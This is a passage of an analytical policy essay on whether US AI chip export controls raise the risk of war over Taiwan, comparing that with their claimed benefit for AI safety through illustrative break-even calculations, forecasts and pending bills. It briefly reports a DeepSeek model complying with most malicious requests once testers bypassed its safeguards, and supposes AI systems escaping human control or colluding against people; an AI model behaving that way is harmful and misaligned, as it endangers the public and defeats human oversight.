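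| Joint Sword-2024B, October 2024 | Lai's National Day speech | Tighter, a year earlier |
| Strait Thunder-2025A, April 2025 | Lai calling China a "foreign hostile force" | Tighter, over two months earlier |
| Justice Mission 2025, December 2025 | A record $11.1 billion US arms sale to Taiwan | Looser, three weeks earlier |

When it announced these exercises, China's military blamed "Taiwan independence" separatists, foreign interference or both, and did not cite chips. The shortest gap in the table is between a loosening of chip rules and an exercise. On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Three weeks later China rehearsed a blockade of Taiwan in what Lin and colleagues call the largest named exercise around the island in recent years by area covered.

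In October 2024, Lai gave a National Day speech that angered Beijing, and China held a military exercise four days later. In October 2025, China restricted rare earths but held no exercise, even though Washington had just extended its blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries. Lai's speech that year left out the phrase Beijing most disliked, that China and Taiwan are "not subordinate to each other". If chip rules drove Chinese pressure on Taiwan, we would expect more of it in 2025. The comparison isn't perfect, because Xi was due to meet Trump later that month and had another reason to keep things calm.

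Some dates fit the chip theory better. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei on 14 September 2020, and the same week unusually many Chinese fighters crossed the median line. But Keith Krach, a senior State Department official, was visiting Taipei, and China's defence ministry said the drills were a response to American collusion with Taiwan. In December 2024, about a week after Washington restricted memory chips, China sent dozens of ships into the waters around Taiwan. Lai had just stopped in Hawaii and Guam on a Pacific tour, but China announced no exercise and gave no reason for the deployment. Because its purpose remains unclear, this deployment is the best place to start looking for a link between chip rules and military pressure.

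Small additions to the American blacklist are much weaker evidence, because the United States makes them so often that one will fall close to almost any exercise. For example, it blacklisted subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese server maker, a week before the Strait Thunder exercise.

### The drop in 2026

The best evidence for the claim is from 2026. Washington loosened the rules on H200 chips in January, and Chinese flights around Taiwan fell to a three-year low in the first half of the year. *Strait Snapshot, June 2026 Update* (Connell and Walberg, 2026) reports 58 per cent fewer flights in June than in the previous June.

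The drop has several other possible causes. Zhang (2026), in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low*, attributes it to better relations between Washington and Beijing, unofficial contacts between Beijing and Taipei, corruption purges in the Chinese armed forces and a change of tactics. Xi met the leader of Taiwan's main opposition party in April. *Xi swops fighter jets for diplomatic hardball to squeeze Taiwan* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Beijing also stepped up its efforts to isolate Lai diplomatically. Better relations between Washington and Beijing probably contributed to both the looser chip rules and the drop in sorties. If so, the two would have moved together even if neither affected the other.

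Not every kind of pressure fell, either. According to Tuckfield (2026), in *Strait Signal*, China's coast guard reportedly inspected close to 200 vessels in a campaign east of Taiwan in June 2026, backed by a new claim of legal jurisdiction there. A quarantine is the kind of action where chips could most affect Beijing's decision, and China practised the methods for one while the American chip rules were relatively loose.

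Pressure also varied a great deal without any major change in the chip rules. Flights around Taiwan rose 47 per cent between August and September. *Strait Snapshot, September 2026 update* (Connell, 2026) links the rise to an approaching summit.

In early November, China massed more than 100 vessels in the western Pacific. A Taiwanese security official called it "silent intimidation" and said the naval deployment was larger than Justice Mission, according to AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). Yang thinks it was probably several overlapping operations rather than a single coordinated exercise (*What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, 2026). Beijing described its aircraft carrier's part in the deployment as routine. The ships gathered before Washington announced the new rule on rented computing.

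China's military barely reacted in the days after that rule. Connell records two joint combat patrols later in November, with 24 and 33 aircraft, compared with 21 and 30 in the two earlier that month. Taiwan reported no Chinese coast guard incursions between 13 and 29 November. Two weeks is too short to rule out a delayed response, but China banned mineral exports only one day after the December 2024 chip rule.

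### Taiwan and chips at the 2026 summits

Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026. If they had made a deal linking chips and Taiwan, we would expect to see something like Washington easing its chip controls in return for less Chinese military pressure, or Beijing accepting the controls in return for less American support for Taiwan.

In May, Washington moved towards Beijing's position by pausing arms sales to Taiwan and clearing about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips. Trump described arms for Taiwan as a "negotiating chip". Tuckfield judged that the balance across the Strait moved slightly in Beijing's favour that month because of American decisions rather than Chinese military escalation. Pham and Scholten say the summit produced no breakthrough on technology restrictions.

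In November, Washington tightened its chip rules days before Trump met Xi, but Trump told Xi that the United States did not support "Taiwan independence", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi asked the United States to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan. The Chinese account mentions neither chips nor export controls. It reports that Xi spoke about AI security risks and human control, and that Trump called for more cooperation on AI. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over AI chips remained unresolved.

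In November, Beijing may have put up with the new chip rule in return for American restraint on Taiwan, because it was pleased with Trump's position on the island. Nothing public confirms this, and Trump had his own reasons to avoid a quarrel over Taiwan. But if Beijing did make such a trade, it values the political question more than the chips.

The pause in arms sales may be another reason for the drop in flights. Washington was already giving Beijing some of what it wanted on Taiwan, so Beijing may have had less need to apply military pressure.

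### How much this test can show

China held six large announced exercises in the 52 months from August 2022 to November 2026, or one every eight or nine months. None came within two months of the start of any of the five tightenings between October 2022 and September 2025. If exercises were timed at random, the chance of this would be about 32 per cent. If each tightening doubled the rate of exercises for two months, it would be about 10 per cent. The record is therefore about three times as likely if chip rules have no effect as if they double the rate.

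The same calculation can't rule out a small effect. If each tightening raised the rate of exercises by only a tenth, the chance of seeing none in those months would be about 28 per cent, too close to the 32 per cent chance with no effect to tell the two apart. Counting unannounced deployments, including the one in December 2024, would also weaken the result somewhat.

Long-term military plans make the annual figures harder to interpret. In October 2020, two years before the AI chip controls, China's leaders announced their goal of modernising the armed forces by 2027. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) says China is still making progress towards it despite the purges. More aircraft and better-trained crews would have produced more flights even without the chip controls. The 2027 goal is a "capability milestone", as Saxena (2026) puts it in *China's Taiwan Tryst and The 2027 Question*,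 rather than a date for war.

Flights and drills are also an imperfect guide to the risk of an attack. China uses them partly as signals, and might send fewer if it were seriously preparing a surprise attack. Outsiders can't see when Chinese leaders discussed using force and decided against it. If chip controls had brought them closer to attacking, but not close enough, the flights and drills might look the same. This test is therefore evidence against the idea that Beijing routinely punishes Taiwan for American chip rules, but much weaker evidence about how much chips would matter in a decision to go to war.

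The next few months will add a little more evidence. The 90-day deadline in the new rule on rented computing falls on 17 February 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). A large Chinese military exercise around that date would support the claim if no dispute over Taiwan's status explained it. An exercise after Taiwan passes its own export law would be harder to interpret, because Beijing could be angry about losing the chips or about Taiwan siding with Washington.

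## Weigh the war risk against the safety case for controls

Some people support chip controls because they think the controls make an AI catastrophe less likely, meaning an event in which advanced AI kills a large part of humanity or permanently escapes human control. They have to weigh that benefit against the chance that controls also make a war over Taiwan more likely. Such a war could end in catastrophe too, through nuclear weapons or by making AI more dangerous, so the two risks can be compared directly.

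### What supporters expect from a lead

In May 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published a policy paper in favour of tighter controls. It hopes that democracies can secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and avoid a "neck-and-neck race" with China. In the better of the paper's two scenarios, America keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months, according to Sherwood News.

Companies in a close race have less time to test their models and more reason to release them early. The paper warns that such a race would erode safety standards, according to The Decoder (2026). Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get round its safeguards. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that American companies would take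 more care if China were further behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls.

Part of Anthropic's case for controls is about power rather than accidents. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei compares selling H200s to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Someone who thinks a world dominated by China's AI would be a catastrophe can weigh that danger against the risk of war, but it is different from the danger of losing control of AI.

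The blogger Scott Alexander makes a more detailed safety case in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one or two years. The safety rules under discussion would add perhaps 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, so America could still train models about 9.8 times as big as China's. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in which large chip exports to China would cut America's advantage in new computing power to about two to one. He considers such exports far more harmful to America's position than any safety rule.

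Alexander's figures also show that America doesn't need a large lead to take low-cost precautions, since it could accept a 2 per cent cost even with a twofold advantage. A lead of a year or more matters for precautions that cause long delays, such as stopping work on a dangerous model for many months while researchers try to make it safe.

### Would America spend the lead on caution?

American companies also race one another, whatever China does. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge never to train a model without first having adequate safety measures. Its new policy commits it only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. Its closest competitors are American, so a bigger lead over China would do little to relieve the pressure to race. The US government could order all the American companies to slow down, and a lead over China would make such an order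 easier to defend.

The safety benefit of the controls depends heavily on how likely America is to use a comfortable lead to slow down. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an AI catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening and that slowing down would halve that risk, a reduction of 5 percentage points. Suppose also that there is a 50 per cent chance the controls make the difference between a close race and a comfortable lead, and a 20 per cent chance that America would use such a lead to slow down. The controls then reduce the risk by 0.5 × 0.2 × 5, or 0.5 percentage points. If the chance that America would slow down is only 2 per cent, the benefit falls to 0.05 percentage points.

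Half a percentage point is a large share of the risk for people who think the total is small. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding forecasting record, gave about 2 per cent. A half-point reduction would require the controls to remove about a quarter of the risk the superforecasters saw, but only a twenty-fourth of the risk the specialists saw.

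### Slowing the race and bargaining for an agreement

Supporters also hope that controls will slow AI development, and the controls probably do slow it in China. But TSMC can make only a limited number of advanced chips, and as Alexander says of exports, a chip sold to China is one that America can't use. Controls therefore send more chips to the American companies that are already ahead, which could bring the most dangerous systems sooner.

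Alexander also thinks Chinese leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and are content to follow a year or two behind. If he is right, America could slow down somewhat without China overtaking it. Controls would then protect against a Chinese attempt to overtake America that is unlikely for now, though Chinese leaders could change their minds.

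Another hope is that controls could help bring about an international agreement. Washington could offer to relax them in exchange for shared limits on AI. Alexander notes that tags that let governments track chips would help them monitor a future pause and make smuggling easier to stop.

Some contributors to AI risk forums expect the opposite. They argue that the controls antagonise Beijing, and that China would never sign an agreement that left it permanently behind. A large American lead would also make Washington less willing to accept equal limits. Nuclear arms control gives this some support, since the superpowers agreed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. However, a country that is behind can also find limits easier to accept if they stop its rival from pulling further ahead.

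### Safety writers on Taiwan

People have asked how export controls affect the risk of catastrophe since the controls began. In a 2022 post, the researcher Stephen Clare asked about their effects on "x-risk", the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. The post is listed in *Export controls*, an index on the EA Forum, a discussion site popular with people worried about AI.

Alexander's argument for controls does not account for a war over Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues do discuss one, and Hendrycks has warned publicly that a China without chips might invade. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025 by a group of AI forecasters, China considers an invasion or a blockade. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that China does so only because America has so much more computing power.

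The same forum post argues that a war could easily come first for reasons unrelated to AI, and criticises AI forecasters for leaving this out of their predictions. If so, much of the danger to AI development from a Taiwan war would exist even without chip controls.

A few forum contributors think the risk of war is a reason to sell China the chips. They argue that if Beijing came to believe that AI was very important and that America was winning, it would have a strong incentive to attack Taiwan, and that war could become nuclear. Selling chips would make Beijing less desperate. One of them adds that several advanced AI systems developed at about the same time might keep one another in check, so a closer race could lower the chance that a single uncontrolled system takes over.

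The better reply to the argument that controls raise the risk of war is that selling chips reassures Beijing only to the extent that it wants to buy them, and it has turned away many that Washington approved. The more common reply, that China wants Taiwan for national reasons anyway, leaves open whether chips could change a close decision. A closer AI race would also not clearly improve safety. Rival AI systems might keep one another in check, but they could also cooperate against people, or their developers could cut more corners to keep up.

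Another forum argument is that the controls give China less reason to stay peaceful. Governments usually reserve severe trade restrictions for outcasts such as Russia, and the wish to avoid that treatment helps deter other countries from starting wars. That deterrent is weaker if China gets some of the treatment without having attacked anyone. But America has limited sales of military technology to China since 1989, and China has yet to face most of the penalties imposed on Russia, so the threat of them remains.

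### A break-even test

Let r be the amount by which controls reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe, and x the amount by which they raise the probability of war. Let h be the amount by which war would raise the probability of a catastrophe of any kind.

Call the chance of war without controls w, and the chance of catastrophe without either controls or war a. The total chance of catastrophe is then a + w·h without controls, and a − r + (w + x)·h with them. The controls lower the total when

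r > x·h

Dividing r by h gives the break-even value of x, the largest increase in the risk of war that the safety benefit could justify. If r is 0.5 points and h is 5 points, the break-even value is 0.005 ÷ 0.05 = 0.1, or 10 points. If h is 20 points, it is 2.5 points.

| Safety benefit (r) | Break-even x if h is 1 point | If h is 5 points | If h is 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 10 points | 2 points | 0.5 points |
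| 0.5 points | 50 points | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| 2 points | Controls always pay | 40 points | 10 points |

These numbers are only illustrations. Nobody has measured r, x or h, and people who agree on the facts can reasonably choose values that differ tenfold.

The test uses the value of x net of any effects that make war less likely. If controls weaken China's armed forces enough to deter an attack, x is negative and the controls help with both war risk and safety. The value should also cover every year in which controls could affect Beijing's decision, because an extra 0.3 points of risk a year adds up to almost 3 points over a decade.

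### How likely forecasters think a war is

Forecasts of war set a ceiling on x, because controls can't be responsible for more than the whole risk. Two sites publish running forecasts. On Metaculus, hundreds of people have answered *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, which the user casens posted in 2022. Far fewer, 90, have answered Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023). Users of the other site bet play money on questions such as Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*

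| Event | Deadline | Probability | Site and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion | Before 2028 | 10% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| China controls at least half of Taiwan | Before 2030 | 13% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Full-scale invasion | Before 2030 | 32% | Manifold, undated |
| Full-scale blockade | Before 2030 | 40% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Full-scale blockade | Before 2035 | 70% | Metaculus, November 2025 |

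Manifold and Metaculus can differ widely on the same event. In late 2025 or early 2026, the forum post on Taiwan war timelines quoted a Manifold probability of about 22 per cent for an invasion by the end of 2027, more than twice the Metaculus figure. Its author thought the Manifold figure was a bit high and had bet against it.

Recent official thinking suggests both figures were too high. On 1 October 2026, The Jerusalem Post published a Reuters report under the headline *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say*, based on two current officials, a former official and another person familiar with the matter. The sources cited delays caused by purges in China's armed forces and Beijing's wish to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. They expected more danger after the election if the ruling party won again.

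ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence research centre, had been more optimistic in March. It expected no attack in 2027 or 2028, and perhaps none in 2029, because of the crisis in China's military leadership and political developments in Taiwan. Both assessments are based on purges and elections, which would matter to Beijing regardless of US chip rules.

A survey for the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) produced a much higher number. TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036* reports that 70 per cent of nearly 450 experts believe China will try to take the island by force within the decade, up from 50 per cent two years earlier. That figure is the share of experts who expect an attack, not the probability of one. If the 70 per cent each thought the chance was 55 per cent and the rest thought it was 10 per cent, the average forecast would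 be about 42 per cent. *Global Foresight 2036* says it aims to provoke thought about possible futures rather than to predict.

Blockades need a separate calculation because they are more likely than invasions but less likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose controls raise the chance of a blockade by 3 points, with an h of 1 point, and the chance of an invasion by half a point, with an h of 5 points. The blockade then adds 0.03 points to the chance of catastrophe and the invasion adds 0.025, so an estimate that covered only invasion would miss more than half of the added risk.

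### What a war would do to AI risk

The value of h is the hardest to judge. It could be negative, because a war would probably slow AI development, which would give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI. The forum post cites one estimate that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a much gloomier prediction that the world's output of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

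They might not be able to use that time well. Companies would still have their existing chips, and governments at war would want the best of them for military projects. According to the post, a war would bring secret crash programmes, attacks on fabs and data centres, and "little room for safety research" if leaders came to see AI as decisive during the fighting. Outside experts could no longer inspect the most powerful systems, and an engineer who found a serious fault would have trouble warning anyone.

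War would also make it harder for Washington and Beijing to cooperate on AI. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with America a year after invading Ukraine. But a frightening crisis can also push rivals to cooperate. Less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the superpowers set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. A short blockade of Taiwan that ended peacefully might help AI talks in the same way, though a long war with many dead almost certainly would not.

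Nuclear war is probably the largest part of h. One amateur forecaster puts the chance that America would fight after an invasion at 50 per cent and the chance that such a war would turn nuclear at 5 per cent, which gives 2.5 percentage points. The forecaster adds about 0.6 points for lost cooperation on AI and pandemics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* notes that a recent Chinese missile test suggests China is better able to strike back after a nuclear attack. That should make each side more reluctant to use nuclear weapons first, but it would make a nuclear war worse if one happened.

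The next table adds invented figures for secrecy and delay to that forecaster's estimates.

| Effect of a war | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | +2.5 points |
| Lost cooperation on AI and pandemics | +0.6 points |
| Secret military AI programmes | +1 point |
| Slower AI development | −1 point |
| Total (h) | +3.1 points |

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 40 per cent, and thinks the delay would cut it by a tenth, would replace the last effect with −4 points and get an h close to zero. If the delay cut the risk by a fifth, h would be about −4 points, and controls would look better the more they raised the chance of war. That conclusion is a reason to doubt the estimate, which treats the delay as useful time for safety work, even though the war causing it would also disrupt that work, and leaves out the people the war would kill.

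The three quantities also tend to rise together. If AI is about to become decisive, a lead is worth more, but Beijing has a stronger motive to disrupt the chip supply and a war is more likely to militarise AI. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, AI is decisive, r is 1 point, x is 4 and h is 20. In the other, AI is not decisive, r is 0, x is 0.2 and h is 3. The average of x·h is about 0.40 points. Multiplying the average x by the average h gives only 0.24, which makes controls look safer than they are. The average r is 0.5, so controls still come out ahead in this example, but by a much smaller margin than the 0.24 figure implies.

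### The war's direct costs

Most wars over Taiwan would not be catastrophes in the sense used here, but they could still kill hundreds of thousands of people, and those deaths need to be counted separately. If controls raised the chance of war by 1 percentage point, and the war killed 500,000 people, the expected death toll would rise by 5,000. Bloomberg's economists estimated in 2024 that a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, so the same increase would add $100 billion to the expected economic cost.

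If supporters are right, an r of half a point is worth far more than that. A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, so a half-point reduction would save 4.1 million lives on average. But if r were a thousandth of a point, the benefit would be about 8,000 lives, and the direct deaths alone would cancel most of that benefit.

Adding up lives in this way also ignores who bears the risk. Safer AI would benefit people everywhere, while many of those killed in the war would be among Taiwan's 23 million people, who have no vote on American export rules.

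### Putting a value on x

The value of x should include only the war risk that controls cause, though critics sometimes count the whole risk of war. If controls account for a twentieth of Manifold's 32 per cent, x is 1.6 points. With an h of 5 points, controls then add 0.08 points to the risk of catastrophe, well below the half-point benefit in the earlier example. Using the full 32 per cent as x raises the added risk to 1.6 points, about three times that benefit.

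Supporters more often leave war out because nobody can estimate its probability well, yet they are willing to guess at r, which is no easier to measure. Leaving war out amounts to estimating x at zero, which is probably too low. Someone who thinks x is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 3 points should use the average, 1.5.

A reasonable central guess is that the controls add about 1 point to the chance of war over the next ten years. This guess is based on the small part chips seem to play in Beijing's motives and the lack of a clear military response to chip rules since 2020. With h between 3 and 10 points, the controls add 0.03 to 0.1 points to the chance of catastrophe. By the earlier calculation of r, the controls would offset the higher figure if there were at least a 4 per cent chance that America would use a comfortable lead to slow down. On a much more pessimistic view, with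 x at 3 points and h at 20, that chance would have to be at least 24 per cent. Supporters who care about safety therefore have as much reason to press Washington on how it would use a lead as on how to keep one.

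## Choose controls that add less to the risk of war

Someone who thinks chip controls are worth some risk of war can still prefer the versions that add least to it. In December 2026, Congress was choosing between several versions. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to put three export-control bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. House Republicans published the text on 8 December.

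### Restrict machines and sell chips

Thompson recommends selling China good chips and tightening the limits on chipmaking machines, and Copeland gave similar advice in 2022. This policy raises C in the decision rule, because China would keep buying chips from Taiwan that a war would cut off. It also lowers D, because more imports and slower progress at Chinese fabs would shrink the share of its AI chips that China makes itself. However, selling China good chips also narrows America's lead.

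Congress is considering tighter controls on chipmaking machines without pairing them with chip sales. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which four senators introduced in April, gives allies 150 days to stop selling certain machines anywhere in China and to stop supplying or servicing listed Chinese fabs. The deadline could be extended once, by 90 days. If an ally still refused, Washington would impose the controls on that country's companies itself. The countrywide ban exempts existing foreign-owned fabs, which should include TSMC's plants in Nanjing and Shanghai. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the aim is to deny China machines it can't build itself.

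The servicing provision matters most for the risk of war. Cutting off parts and repairs for ASML's older machines is one of the best threats the allies have left, and doing it now would use up that threat. Faisal reports that negotiators have since softened the provision, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of being banned from servicing them. Washington could renew that permission in peacetime and cancel it if China attacked.

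The bill could also divide the governments that would have to refuse service to captured fabs in Taiwan. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to try to stop it. ASML gets about a fifth of its revenue from China. The EU's trade commissioner wants allies to agree on such limits rather than have Washington impose them. Senator Ruben Gallego called the bill too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027.

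### Sell chips a step behind the best

The January 2026 rule on the H200 is already a control that adds less to the risk of war. That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000. This includes the H200 but not a Blackwell processor, which is well over the limit at roughly 38,000. For each chip, a seller may send China no more than half the number it has shipped to customers in the United States.

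The defence bill would write a 50 per cent cap into law and require the Commerce Department to refuse every licence for the most advanced chips, according to RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state news agency that quotes the text. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the three bills, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. Its sponsor, Jim Banks, got it into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

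If China buys older chips, D falls and C rises, but by less than if it bought the best ones, and America gives up less of its lead. Beijing's limits on H200 imports have kept the effect small so far. A fixed performance limit of 21,000 also falls further behind the best chips with every new generation, so Beijing can expect its legal supply to get relatively worse. A limit set at, say, half the performance of the best chip on sale would keep the relative gap constant and do more for S, the value of waiting.

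The government did not adopt the rule to prevent a war. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

### Rent out computing power

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia loses access to them as soon as the owner cuts off its account, whereas one that has bought chips keeps them through a war. Renting chips to Chinese companies therefore raises C more than selling them the same number does. It also lowers D, because China would lose its rented computing power as well as new deliveries if it attacked Taiwan. China's armed forces couldn't put rented chips into weapons, though they could use them to train models.

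Renting also makes it possible to monitor what customers do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites tests in which software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Those tests took place in data centres that cooperated, and nobody has properly tested the method against customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a large job between several providers. Cutting off an account would not take back a model that a Chinese company had already trained and copied to China.

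American policy is moving the other way. The November 2026 rule restricts large rentals by Chinese companies. The House has passed a separate bill against such rentals, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The AI OVERWATCH Act also addresses them. As far as war risk is concerned, limiting rentals may be the least helpful of the current restrictions, because Chinese companies were eager to rent while Beijing was turning away chips it could have bought. But their eagerness also suggests that rentals were helping Chinese developers catch up.

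### Leave something to take away

American rules don't restrict most mature chips, and a supporter of the controls who cares about AI safety has little reason to restrict them, since they don't train advanced models and continued trade in them keeps C up. Pham and Scholten would go further and limit controls to technology with direct military uses. The MATCH Act would instead tighten controls, and its targets include Hua Hong, which makes mostly mature chips but, according to the bill, is trying to make advanced ones.

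The same reasoning applies to any measure that would hurt more in a war than it does now. Washington could keep supplies such as photoresist and spare parts flowing and promise to stop them if China blockaded or invaded Taiwan. This would raise C without lowering S, but Chinese fabs could make somewhat more chips in the meantime.

A promise of this kind is more believable if Congress has written it into law. In 2023 Senator Dan Sullivan introduced the STAND with Taiwan Act, which would have required broad sanctions on Chinese officials, banks and companies after an invasion. The bill expired at the end of that Congress. The chip bills of 2026 would take effect whatever Beijing does about Taiwan, so they give Beijing no added reason to hold back.

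### Expiry dates and conditions

The expiry dates and removal conditions that Pham and Scholten want would work by raising S, the expected chance of continued trade. In Copeland's example, an expiry date that raised S from 0.3 to 0.5 would lift the value of peace from 92.5 to 97.5. The country would then wait, because an attack is worth only 95.

The bills give Beijing little opportunity to get the controls lifted. The AI OVERWATCH Act sets a minimum term for its ban, which nothing Beijing does would shorten. If the ban became law at the end of 2026, it could end in mid-2028 at the earliest, between Taiwan's presidential election and America's, when each side will be watching the other closely. The MATCH Act provides relief only for allies. Washington may lift the controls it imposed on an ally's companies once the ally adopts equivalent ones, and must restore them within 60 days of finding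 that the ally has weakened its own.

Beijing would have reason to doubt an expiry date that Congress can extend. Conditions for easing the controls could be more convincing, but China could exploit some of them. If Washington offered chips in return for fewer military flights around Taiwan, China could first increase the flights and then cut them back to get the chips. Conditions about the chips themselves, such as letting inspectors check who uses them, avoid this problem.

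Pham and Scholten accept that their advice depends on when war is likely. Someone who thinks the danger is high now but will be low later might prefer to keep the largest possible technological edge for the next few years. They also point out that controls gain time only if the US government enforces them consistently, which it has not done since 2025.

### Offer chips for verified limits on AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is the only design that could both reduce the risk of war and directly improve safety. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified that they regulate the training of the most powerful AI systems. Governments would start with a registry that gives each chip its own identity, then add random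 audits, and later build checks into the chips.

If China joined, it would have a way to regain access (higher S), more to lose by attacking (higher C) and less to gain from stopping Taiwan's output (lower D). But no government has adopted the plan, and much of the technology for it doesn't exist yet. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or limiting AI hardware and found that those a treaty most needs are the least developed. A meter inside the chip that counts its calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, the meters would be in wide enough use some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

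The Chip Security Act could start the registry, because it would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. But a registry of American chips would miss most of China's new supply, which is Chinese-made, so Beijing would have to let inspectors count those chips too. Its consent will be needed more as Chinese fabs improve, which is a reason to begin negotiating before the hardware is ready.

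### Measures that go with the controls

Several things outside export policy affect the same terms without requiring supporters to give up any of America's lead. One is the order in which chipmaking moves to America. Pham and Scholten welcome TSMC's Arizona fabs as a hedge, but they would spread the rest of the supply chain among allies rather than copy it all in the United States, because a self-sufficient America would be less willing to defend Taiwan. The most useful step is probably to build a packaging plant. After a halt, even a small plant would let America match China's current output of AI chips, which would sharply reduce D while leaving America dependent on Taiwan for most of its supply. Further fabs would reduce D less and weaken America's interest in the island more.

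Taiwan's own defences work mainly by lowering p, the chance that an attack succeeds. In the earlier example, the control added 5 units to the value of attacking. With a political value of 104, lowering p by just under five percentage points would cancel that. More mines and missiles would help against an invasion, and larger stocks of fuel, protected substations and restarted reactors would help against a blockade. These measures would help whether or not chips matter to Beijing, so a supporter can back them even if unsure about everything else.

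Assurances about Taiwan's status, such as the one Donald Trump gave at the November summit, raise S by preserving the hope of peaceful unification. They can backfire if Beijing concludes that America would not fight, so they work best alongside arms sales.

How Taiwan enforces the controls also affects the risk. If it bans all AI chip sales to China, Beijing can accuse it of siding with America. That accusation would be harder to make against a law that bans smuggling restricted hardware to any country. Taipei Times reports that when Taiwan announced its first arrests of suspected chip smugglers in May, it did not mention that the servers had gone through Japan. Quiet enforcement like this stops some smuggling without making each case a political gesture.

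American officials could also talk less about winning. The disruption motive is strong only if Chinese leaders think AI will soon decide which country dominates, and Washington keeps suggesting that it will. The U.S. Senate bill describes AI as "transforming military affairs and the balance of power". More modest language would not require letting China have more chips, but its effect would be limited because Beijing can also see how much American companies are spending on data centres.

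### The danger of rewarding threats

Critics of softer controls argue that selling chips to China would strengthen the army that might invade Taiwan, and would teach Beijing that it can win concessions by threatening the island.

In the earlier example, each percentage point that extra chips added to p would raise the value of attacking by about one unit. If looser controls raised p by five points or more, they would make war more likely on balance, regardless of how they affected Beijing's other motives. H200 sales alone probably wouldn't raise p that much, because armies need few chips, but a decade of unrestricted sales of chipmaking machines might. That is a reason to keep the limits on machines even while selling some chips.

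The argument that concessions would encourage more threats is harder to answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that quarantining Taiwan would do China 10 units of harm and that American concessions on chips would bring it 30 units of benefit. If Beijing sees a 20 per cent chance of winning those concessions, it expects a net loss of 4 units. If Washington gives way once and Beijing raises its estimate to 50 per cent, Beijing expects a net gain of 5 from trying again. China has already won relief from limits on chip design software by withholding rare earths. It has not yet won any by threatening Taiwan, but if it did, it would similarly learn that pressure works.

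The risk of rewarding aggression is a reason to loosen controls only when Beijing isn't threatening Taiwan, on a published schedule, and to state that a blockade or attack would end access to the chips. It doesn't mean that every sale rewards aggression. Congress could help by limiting what a president can give away under pressure. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump on the controls during the September summit. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, but that power would also make it harder for a president to promise Beijing that the controls would end in return for good behaviour.

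### Less temptation or a longer lead

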